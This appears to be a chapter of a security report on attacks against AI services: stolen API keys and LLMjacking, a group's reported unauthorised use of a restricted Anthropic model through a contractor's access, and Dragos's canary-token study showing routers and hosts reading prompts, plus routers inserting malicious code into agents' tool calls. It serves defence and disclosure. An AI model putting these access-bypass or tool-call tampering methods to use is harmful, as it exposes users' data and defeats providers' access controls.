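Both methods depend on where the customer keeps the private key. If it is in an ordinary file, malware can copy it along with the token. For example, programs use Amazon's long-standing access keys to sign requests without sending the secret, but customers often store the secret as text, and thieves take it from there. A security chip can sign requests without releasing the private key, as in Google's BeyondCorp laptops.

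The attacker who poisoned agent-framework appears to have stolen both a certificate and its private key. Microsoft's internal publishing service accepted the two together as proof of identity, so requiring a certificate didn't stop the attacker. Microsoft hasn't said how the theft happened.

Binding can also get in the way of work. LiteLLM had allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop in its office. Days before the October attack, it relaxed the rule so that two engineers could publish daily fixes, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The old rule might have stopped the attacker, but the attacker also had an owner's token and used it to switch off other protections.

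Keeping the private key in a chip would probably defeat malware that copies whatever it finds and leaves. It wouldn't stop an intruder who stays on the machine, because the intruder can get signatures from the chip just as the customer's program does. DPoP lets the provider require a fresh number from its own server in each proof, so the intruder can't stockpile signatures. The intruder must therefore keep using the victim's machine and loses access when the victim removes the malware.

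That would make resale harder but wouldn't end it. Google has seen criminals set up their own forwarding services inside victims' cloud accounts, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Subscribers' prompts can then reach the model through machines the victim controls. Binding doesn't help with an open gateway either, because the gateway signs requests for anyone who sends it a prompt.

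### Expiry, address lists, spending caps and scanning

If the two keys that Wiz followed had expired after an hour, they would have been useless by the time resellers began using them heavily.

But an hour is long enough for an automated attack. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down. The attacker had used a long-lived key to obtain temporary credentials, so the temporary ones offered little extra protection.

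The agent-framework malware tried something similar. Besides copying stored secrets, it requested new tokens from Azure and other services on behalf of the infected machine. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether any of these requests succeeded. If any did, replacing the machine's passwords and keys wouldn't cancel the tokens already issued.

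Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends deleting software build machines after each job and blocking outbound connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking is particularly useful here because the malware had to send what it collected to an outside website. Blocking wouldn't help if the thief used the infected machine to send prompts to an approved AI provider.

An allow-list of network addresses would have blocked the home connection that tested the keys in Wiz's cases. The person who poisoned agent-framework got past such a filter. Microsoft's publishing service rejected the attacker's first attempt, from Amazon's cloud, but accepted a second from an address owned by Microsoft. Microsoft rents many of its addresses to Azure customers, so if the filter accepted those too, anyone with an Azure account could have passed it. The law firm should therefore list the exact address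 of its server rather than its cloud company's whole range.

Spending caps limit a customer's losses even when the thief is using the customer's own machine. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, a thief would spend about $2,000 a minute and reach a $3,000 monthly cap in about 90 seconds. The customer would lose at most $3,000, but its own requests would also stop until it replaced the key and raised the cap.

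A cap has to be set in money, because the cost of a request varies widely. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim about $2 per call, while the successful calls in Wiz's two cases cost roughly 6 cents each. The cap must also cover the whole account. One group used a stolen key to try to create others, and another attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to get round limits. A program that only needs to summarise contracts should not have permission to create keys or change the cap.

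Large users may find it hard to set a useful cap. METR could not cap its keys at the time, and a limit high enough for its normal experiments might still have allowed an expensive theft. It now monitors its keys for unusual use. Caps and monitoring do little to stop someone who needs only a few cheap requests to make illegal images.

Scanning public code for leaked keys can give a customer an early warning, but someone has to act on it. In June 2024 researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately published an Amazon key on GitHub. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that Amazon warned them the same day and restricted the key on 1 August. But the key still worked with Bedrock, and criminals used it to send more than 75,000 prompts over two days in early August. Amazon added a block on Bedrock that October, according to Wiz's *llmjacking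 for roleplaying campaign*.

A warning about one leaked key may be a sign of a larger theft. In April 2026, OpenAI reportedly told a customer of the hosting company Vercel about a leaked key nine days before Vercel disclosed a breach. Trend Micro notes that the only source for this is the customer's own report.

| Defence | Thief has copied a credential | Thief runs code on the customer's machine | Gateway answers anyone |
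|---|---|---|---|
| Private key in a security chip | Prevents use elsewhere | Thief can use the chip while the code runs | No protection |
| Expiry within an hour | Limits use to an hour | Thief may request a new credential | No protection |
| Exact address allow-list at the provider | Blocks use from other addresses | No protection | No protection |
| Account-wide spending cap | Limits the bill | Limits the bill if the thief can't change it | Limits the bill |
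| Leaked-key scanning | Helps if the credential is public | No protection | No protection |

Open gateways need a different fix. The owner has to require a login and, if only staff use the gateway, close it to the public internet.

### Who pays and who gets the blame

The account holder normally gets the bill, and refunds depend on the provider. After the Railway theft, Amazon and Google began refunding customers under their fraud policies, while OpenAI reviewed claims individually. The model-routing company OpenRouter kept its no-refund policy. Anthropic was still discussing the matter when Railway published its report. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers would not refund.

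That was the right outcome for customers, who had stored their keys where Railway intended. But it depends on the hosting company having enough money. Zeabur, another platform attacked that autumn, decided to close because of its breach.

Refunds may cost providers less than the amounts billed, because a company that runs its own models charges more than it spends on computing. A router is less able to afford refunds if it has already paid another company to run the model. Refunds also give providers a financial reason to look for stolen keys, whereas they would earn money from the theft if customers always had to pay.

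A customer whose account is hijacked may find it harder to clear itself of blame than to have the charges removed. When a thief uses the account to make illegal images or plan an attack, the provider's records lead first to the customer. Symantec notes that criminals use hijacked access partly to avoid having their own accounts banned, so the victim may lose its account instead. Most of the prompts sent with Permiso's key involved sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. The criminals used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet more than any other model. Anthropic told SC Media that when users submit child sexual abuse material, it reports the material to the US organisation that receives such reports.

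In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft sued the people behind the tools and treated the customers whose keys they stole as victims. A law firm whose key was stolen could point to requests from unfamiliar addresses as evidence that someone else had sent them. This would be harder if the thief had used the firm's own server or gateway, because the requests would come from the firm's usual address. The firm would then need its own record of what its program had sent, stored where the intruder couldn't alter it.

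## Entry through a contractor: unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small online group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, through access that one member had from contract work. The criminals who sold hijacked model access had instead relied on strangers' credentials.

### Why Anthropic limited the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in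 the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the owners of important software to repair as many flaws as possible before then. It set up Project Glasswing to give access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. Meanwhile, it planned to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous answers, and to test them first on a less capable model.

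The restriction limited who could send prompts to the model. An outsider who gained that access could use the model to search for flaws much as a partner could, without stealing any weights. Anthropic therefore had to identify who was using the model, on its own API and on the three cloud services through which it planned to offer the model to partners.

### What the group said it did

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, based on documents and one unnamed person. That person belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search sites such as GitHub. A long extract in a Slashdot post of the same title describes how the group got in. The person had done contract work for another company evaluating Anthropic's models, and had permission to use models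 and software for that work. The group then used the format Anthropic had used for other models to guess where Mythos Preview was hosted.

The group said it got in on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. It provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). This evidence makes it likely that the group had access, but doesn't show how it got in or everything it did afterwards.

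Anthropic did not confirm the group's account but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside company uses to work with Anthropic's models. It had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

| Claim | Basis |
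|---|---|
| The group used Mythos Preview | One person's account, supported by documents, screenshots and a demonstration |
| It got in through a contractor's access | The same person's account; consistent with Anthropic's mention of a vendor |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic said it had no evidence that they were affected |
| The group sent no prompts about cybersecurity | The person's account only |
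| It could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The person's account only |

The best-supported date for the group's entry is 7 April, the date of Anthropic's announcement and the day on which Bloomberg placed the entry. Fortune (2026) put both the model's debut and the entry in February, while Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) gave 10 April. The launch partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, but nobody has shown that the group had it that early.

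Accounts also differ on the role of Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models and had recently suffered a data breach. Bloomberg reported that details in the stolen data helped the group guess the model's location, while Breached.Company's headline describes the group as entering through "Mercor's Backdoor". Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that gave the contractor access, so there is no good basis for assuming it was Mercor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* distinguishes the two more carefully, reporting that the group combined a contractor's credentials with information from the Mercor leak.

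Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Most of what is known about the method still comes from the person who says they used it.

### Three checks on a request

When a request for Mythos Preview arrives with a contractor's login, the service should check that the login is valid, that the contractor is allowed to use the model, and that the request comes from an approved machine. Passing one of these checks doesn't imply passing the others. A valid login may belong to a contractor who isn't allowed to use the model, or someone else may be using the login.

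According to the group, the contractor's credentials were valid and came with real permission to use Anthropic's systems, so a service that checked only the login would have correctly accepted them. Breached.Company claims that the credentials "still functioned", which suggests that the contractor's work had ended and nobody had cancelled them. Bloomberg's report doesn't establish this. If it is true, cancelling the credentials on time would have kept the group out.

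It is also unclear whose login the other members used. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker opened the model to colleagues, which could mean sharing a password, passing on a key or typing in their prompts.

The check on whether the user was entitled to this particular model appears to have failed. Permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models should not have included every model the company was running. If the service had compared each request with a list of people approved for Mythos Preview, it would have refused the group's request even though they had guessed the model's location. The group reportedly needed only the contractor's existing access and that guess. Anthropic's naming habits made the location easy to guess, but even a well-hidden location is a poor substitute for a list of permissions.

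The "location" may have been a web address, as The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports, or the name a program uses to select a model in an API request, and the remedy is the same for both.

The contractor may instead have been allowed to evaluate Mythos Preview and broken the rules by letting others use it. In that case the service was right to accept the contractor, and the failure was in not preventing the contractor from sharing access. But an evaluator assigned to the model would normally know where to find it without guessing. The group's claim to have reached other unreleased models also suggests that a permission was too broad. One Slashdot commenter suspected that Anthropic had reused an existing group of preview testers instead of creating a separate permission for Mythos, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

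**Is the request coming from an approved machine?** The public facts don't settle this. If group members sent prompts from their own computers, Anthropic and its vendor either didn't restrict which machines could be used or had restrictions that didn't work. If all the prompts went through the contractor's approved computer, a device check like Google's or a credential bound to that computer would still have let them through.

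Monitoring might have caught the group even after it had passed all three checks. The members said they avoided detection by asking for simple things such as basic websites, which a filter for attempts to write attack software would not flag. Comparing the accounts that had used Mythos Preview with a list of authorised users could have exposed the group on its first day. Summer Fowler, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends logging which model each person used and why, as well as who got in. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg's report, which came two weeks after the announcement.

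### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users of restricted models

In June 2026 Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with safeguards that barred its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Anthropic released this model, Claude Fable 5, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. It could now open the model to everyone and reserve the more dangerous functions for people it had vetted.

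Blocking those functions also blocks some legitimate security work. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research teams, said this might happen and that the company was being deliberately conservative, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had said that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities. The two positions are compatible because a filter that refuses most security questions is much easier to build than one that distinguishes defenders from attackers.

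OpenAI was already using a similar two-tier system in June, vetting security researchers and organisations to decide who could use its less restricted models. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* names GPT-5.4-Cyber as one of these models.

Anthropic's vetting became much more detailed in October 2026, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Project Glasswing's members moved into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these conditions:

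| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
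| Login | MFA, phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA and single sign-on |
| Staff and machines | No specific requirement listed | Background checks, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Individuals have to show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Companies supply their registration details. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence that they do this kind of work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic also considers whether someone might divert the abilities to another use, and whether a government could force the applying organisation to hand over its access.

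These rules address the check that seems to have failed in April. An administrator has to assign approved access to a particular role or workspace, so approval doesn't automatically cover everyone in a large company. In the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only people on the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people.

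Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys. In the console, keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, and from 15 December that tier no longer allows keys at all. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives short-lived access, so there is no permanent key to steal.

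Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys itself, because the console keeps a workspace inactive until the workspace complies. It asks the customer to declare that the controls on staff and machines are in place. A declaration gives Anthropic grounds to withdraw access from a careless customer, but it is much weaker than Google's checks on its own laptops. A customer could declare in good faith that it controls every device, unaware that a contractor has been working from a home computer.

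To monitor for misuse, the programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data, and people review the warnings that automated systems raise. Amazon Bedrock didn't support that human review, so at first only organisations exempt from the retention rule could join the programme through it. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible customers will be able to keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. This may suit a bank that doesn't want to give Anthropic a list of its unfixed security flaws, but if a customer is suspected of misuse, the evidence will be in systems that customer controls.

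A security company that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval. Its own staff may run the model and deliver a finished report, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts. Otherwise, a company with 75 approved users could let thousands of unvetted people use the model through its product.

These rules all apply to customers and don't mention companies that evaluate models for Anthropic. The April group reportedly got in through one of those companies. Anthropic may hold them to equally strict terms in private, but outsiders can't tell.

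### Should more defenders have access?

By June, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla's technology chief said Mythos had found 271 in the latest version of Firefox, as reported in TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

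Anthropic argued that access would have to expand much further. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A water company without access would then have to defend its systems against attackers who had such a model. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best defensive tools. In August it widened access to Mythos 5's security functions through partner companies and offered $35 million in credits to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

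Anthropic says that partners now find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them. So the model helps a company a lot if it can repair its own widely used software, but another company searching the same software mostly adds to the backlog of repairs.

But each new partner brings its own employees, contractors and suppliers. In Fowler's words, a company's perimeter is "only as strong as the least-governed partner in the chain". *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post about Anthropic's safety policy, points out that the launch partners had the model weeks before the announcement, and argues that very large damage was already possible through them.

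The risk of unauthorised access grows with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n partners, or 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200. If stricter rules cut each partner's chance to 0.2%, the figure for 200 partners falls to 33%, lower than for 50 partners at 1%. The 1% and 0.2% are invented, but the calculation shows that a larger programme can be safer than a small one if its members are much more careful.

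The April incident is weak evidence for keeping the list of partners short. By the group's account, it got in through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, so it could have done the same with only five partners in Project Glasswing. The incident better supports giving each person permission to use particular models, and applying that rule to Anthropic's suppliers as strictly as to its customers. With those controls, admitting more organisations that maintain critical software seems worth the added risk, since Anthropic can cut off an account that someone misuses, although an intruder would still know about any flaws the model had already found.

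## Who can read a prompt on its way to the model: the Dragos canary experiment

Anthropic vets the users of its restricted models to know who is sending prompts. Customers also have reason to ask who can read their prompts, particularly if they reach a model through a router or reseller. From July to November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos put traceable secrets into nearly two million prompts, sent them to widely used AI services, and watched for anyone trying to use the secrets. The results showed that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for others. Some resellers were also reading prompts through the access they already had.

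### A prompt's route through several companies

Suppose the law firm buys access through a router because one key gives it hundreds of models and one bill. Its request to summarise a contract might travel like this:

1. The firm's program opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the contract.
2. The router decrypts the request and chooses a reseller that offers the model. It opens a new encrypted connection and sends the contract on, using its own key.
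3. The reseller decrypts the request, encrypts it again and sends it to a company that hosts the model.
4. The hosting company decrypts the request and runs the model. The answer returns through the same companies, and each of them can read it.

An eavesdropper on any of the three connections sees only encrypted data, but three companies have had the contract in readable form. Of these, the firm chose only the router. The firm's program can check only the router's certificate, because it never connects to the other two companies.

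Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. The researchers sent Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys through them as bait, and 17 of the free routers interacted with the keys. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after the researchers exposed the wallet's private key.

Nine routers, one of them paid, changed the answers. They put malicious code into tool calls, the instructions a model gives to a customer's software to run a command or install a program. One router began making changes only after 50 requests. Another changed only sessions where the software ran commands without asking for approval, so a short test could have missed both. The customer cannot verify that a tool call is what the model wrote. If the hosting company signed each answer, the customer could detect changes, but intermediaries could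 still read the text.

The same researchers set up poorly secured relays of their own on 20 domains, and other services began routing traffic through them. This traffic totaled about two billion tokens, included 440 coding sessions from 398 projects or machines, and exposed 99 credentials. The people working on those projects had probably never heard of the relays.

Some intermediaries sell logs of their users' requests, and SenseTime bought transcripts collected this way. Intermediaries may also supply a different model from the one they advertise. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a proxy's "Gemini-2.5" on medical exam questions. It scored 37%, compared with almost 84% for the real model on Google's API.

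In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned about leaks through services that relay prompts to foreign models, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Developers in mainland China use these relay services because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users there.

### How Dragos traced its secrets

The experiment was led by HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a widely used program for testing whether attackers can break into a system. His team used canary tokens, which are planted secrets with no legitimate use, so any use proves someone read them. The secrets included web links, server passwords, the names of private code repositories, and working AWS keys for empty accounts. According to Hackaday, the team sent each secret only once, to one provider. When someone tried a key, the researchers could look up which prompt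 had contained it.

A single provider may still involve several companies. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that, to find out which company had leaked a secret, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. The table shows this comparison with two resellers, A and B, and two hosting companies, X and Y.

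| Route from the router | If reseller A leaks | If host X leaks | If the router leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | Secrets used | Secrets used | Secrets used |
| A, then Y | Secrets used | No use | Secrets used |
| B, then X | No use | Secrets used | Secrets used |
| B, then Y | No use | No use | Secrets used |

The comparison works only if the researchers know which companies are on each route. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that they mapped about 2,000 routes using error messages and image requests. A reseller's error message may include the host's, which can reveal who the host is. A server that fetches an image linked in a prompt also reveals its network address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the researchers couldn't identify.

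Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route. A number this large is useful because a thief may copy only some requests and try only some of the keys in them. If a thief copies 1% of the requests on a route and tries half of the keys in them, each planted key has a 0.5% chance of being tried. The chance of catching the thief with n keys is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39% for 100 keys and over 99% for 1,000. The copying and trying rates are invented, and real thieves may not copy requests at random. The largest theft Dragos found happened in a few short periods, which a test lasting one afternoon would probably have missed.

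### What happened to the secrets

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest of the three break-ins dates from mid-July, and that none of the hosting companies knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained about 200 AWS keys.

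The attackers tested some of the keys within hours. They looked through the accounts for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models in Amazon's Bedrock, and added users of their own so they could get back in later. They used the planted keys to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The attempts on Bedrock suggest that they were partly after access to models, as were the thieves who took customers' keys from Railway.

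The hosting company had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the company's systems. This is convincing, because attackers who took only finished conversations would not have had the rejected requests. The conclusion also implies that the attackers didn't need to reach the machines running the model. Limits on outbound traffic would help little, because prompts, like the answers that distillers collect, are tiny compared with model weights.

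Other secrets leaked through a marketplace that Dragos did not name, which sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Resellers who turned on ordinary request logging could read and keep their customers' prompts. Those that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted logins one at a time. Choosing by price may favour resellers who profit from the prompts, because they can afford to charge less for the answers.

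Dragos also found that a Chinese AI company's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The systems opened about two-thirds of the links in prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Moore later identified the company to Reuters as MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation.

### How much the canaries prove

Nobody could realistically guess an AWS key, so whoever used one must have got it from the prompt or from Dragos's own records. A leak at Dragos would probably have exposed keys from every route, but the stolen keys came from particular companies and periods. This is strong evidence of break-ins, even though Dragos hasn't named the companies and outsiders can't check its records.

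Opening a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Companies run programs that automatically open links to check for malware, and Dragos recorded large American providers returning to fetch links after a request. A later visit shows that some system extracted the link and kept it until then, but not that a person read the prompt or that anyone kept the rest of it.

The experiment can't show that a company is safe. A thief who copies contracts but ignores the passwords in them never triggers a canary, so more than three companies may have been breached. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) points out that it would be equally wrong to assume that every provider leaks.

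Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This seems right, because the hosting companies processed those requests alongside the bait, and an attacker copying everything that arrived would have had no reason to leave them out. But a stranger trying a real customer's password doesn't trigger an alert, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how many victims there were.

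### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, a hosting company promises not to store prompts, but it still has to read them to answer them. Attackers took requests marked for zero retention from two of the three breached companies. This doesn't prove that either company broke its promise, because an attacker can copy requests as they arrive, even if the company never stores them.

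The promise not to keep prompts does protect against a thief who comes looking for old ones. Together AI, an American hosting company, said that someone had downloaded samples of prompts it had stored in June and July. If it hadn't kept those samples, no one could have downloaded them.

The promise also may not apply to every company on the route. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore warning that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The first hop is the company that receives the customer's request, and it may truthfully promise to store nothing and then forward the prompt to another company that stores it. The customer has to rely on contracts between companies it doesn't deal with.

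OpenRouter offers two settings that affect where a request goes, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). One restricts the request to companies eligible for zero retention, and the other excludes companies that may store data. The default allows storage. A separate account setting excludes companies that train models on prompts, but not those that only store them. A customer could easily turn off training and wrongly assume that nobody was storing its data.

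AI developers are looking for ways to detect misuse without keeping readable prompts. OpenAI describes an arrangement, similar to Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that keeps zero-retention customers' content on systems those customers control. Automated programs examine the content and send back limited warnings without showing the prompts to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI is also developing a version that would store the content on its own systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

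Both versions reduce the readable text a thief could find in OpenAI's storage, but neither hides a prompt while the model is processing it. The customer would need attestation for that, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

### OpenRouter removes three companies

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three hosting companies from its service. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 listings, each of which is one company's offer to run one model. The researchers had flagged some of these listings, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. It said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected.

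ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, and that nothing linked the three companies' own disclosures to the removals. OpenRouter still had not published the names by 1 December. The disclosures describe very different failures:

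| Company | What it said happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, which let someone download stored prompts | Samples from June and July for three models |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained application credentials | Requests from OpenRouter for one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
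| Novita | A configuration mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own API | Some requests for MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November |

The three companies OpenRouter removed may not all be among the three that Dragos found had been breached. If ENTER.CO named the removed companies correctly, one was Novita, which described a routing mistake rather than a break-in. The dates in Phala's account fit the large theft in late October, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

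OpenRouter says it will adapt Dragos's method for continuous testing, and that listings must pass validation before they regain zero-retention status. The testing may prove more valuable than the removals, because until now customers mostly had to take hosting companies' word for what they did with prompts. A company could still cheat by learning to recognise the planted secrets and leaving them alone, so the secrets will have to look real.

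Notifying affected customers privately is less satisfactory. A company that used one of the removed hosts directly, or through another router, might not have received OpenRouter's warning. If the hosts had been named publicly, those customers would have known to replace any passwords they had sent.

### MiniMax's explanation

MiniMax said in a statement on 24 November that its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. Some of the affected requests were marked for zero retention. MiniMax turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that anyone had disclosed prompts or answers to third parties.

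An automatic scanner could explain some of the evidence. According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, someone or something using an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after Dragos sent them. This happened only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

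However, a scanner doesn't easily explain why one link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging service. Devices in Beijing and Shanghai then opened the link. An employee investigating a suspicious link might have posted it there, but that would mean someone had seen part of a customer's prompt. Dragos also recorded attempts to download private code mentioned in requests to MiniMax. These attempts came after the automatic opening of links had apparently stopped on 22 October, and nobody has established who made them. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax's statement addressed neither the Feishu link nor the attempted downloads.

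Deleting the stored links protects customers from further leaks, but it also removes records that an outside investigator could have used to check MiniMax's account of events.

The customers may not have known that MiniMax would receive their prompts. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, said it had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that nobody would process its customers' data in China. Atlas Cloud and MiniMax agreed that the links leaked after Atlas Cloud had forwarded the requests. Atlas Cloud stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used the affected models to treat any secrets in their requests as exposed. OpenRouter warned its customers about prompts that had reached MiniMax directly or through three other resellers.

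Chinese rules forbid AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that can identify a user, or passing users' records to others. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably do little to protect a foreign customer whose prompt arrives through an American reseller.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Besides prompts, hosting companies often hold datasets that customers upload and versions of models that customers train on the companies' machines. Fireworks AI, an American hosting company with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026.

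The company detected the first intrusion on 6 October. An intruder had used internal credentials to read environment variables belonging to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customers' accounts. According to Infobae, the company said at the time that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts.

UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says a later investigation found that the attackers had reached payment information and, in some cases, confidential data, datasets and partly built AI models. So when a company says early on that it has found no evidence of theft, it may not have finished investigating.

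In the second break-in, on 24 October, the attackers got into the systems of an outside cloud company that houses Fireworks' servers and reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data. Fireworks said it was working with Notion, Cursor and other partners to limit the damage. Investigators have not identified the attackers.

Stealing a partly built model is weight theft on a smaller scale. If the law firm had trained an open-weight model on its own contracts, the original weights would already be public, but the changes would belong to the firm and might reveal something about the contracts. The firm would not have controlled the internal credentials used in the first break-in or the cloud company in the second.

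SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has suggested that AI developers' efforts to block distillation pushed attackers towards companies like Fireworks. This is plausible because a hosting company may have stored prompts and answers that a distiller would otherwise have to collect through thousands of fake accounts. Its customers may also have left keys to other companies' models in the environment variables of evaluation jobs, because developers often use a strong model to grade a weaker one.

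So far, the public evidence is too weak to support the distillation theory. Wiz could not tie that autumn's attacks on AI platforms to a single group, and the thieves in Dragos's largest case spent their time searching AWS accounts for more credentials, which suggests ordinary theft at least as much as distillation. Stronger evidence would be a rival model trained on the stolen conversations, or signs that the attackers had taken answers from leading models and ignored other valuable data.

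### Shortening the route

The law firm could keep its prompts away from all these companies by running a model on its own machines. Dragos thinks most teams should do this only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine it lists is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Such a machine can run only open-weight models that fit in its memory, so the firm may have to accept worse summaries.

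Otherwise, Dragos recommends buying directly from a major provider. The customer then has to trust fewer companies, though the provider can still be breached or share data with others. Customers who need a router can choose the hosting companies themselves instead of accepting the default pool, and can avoid reseller marketplaces for sensitive work.

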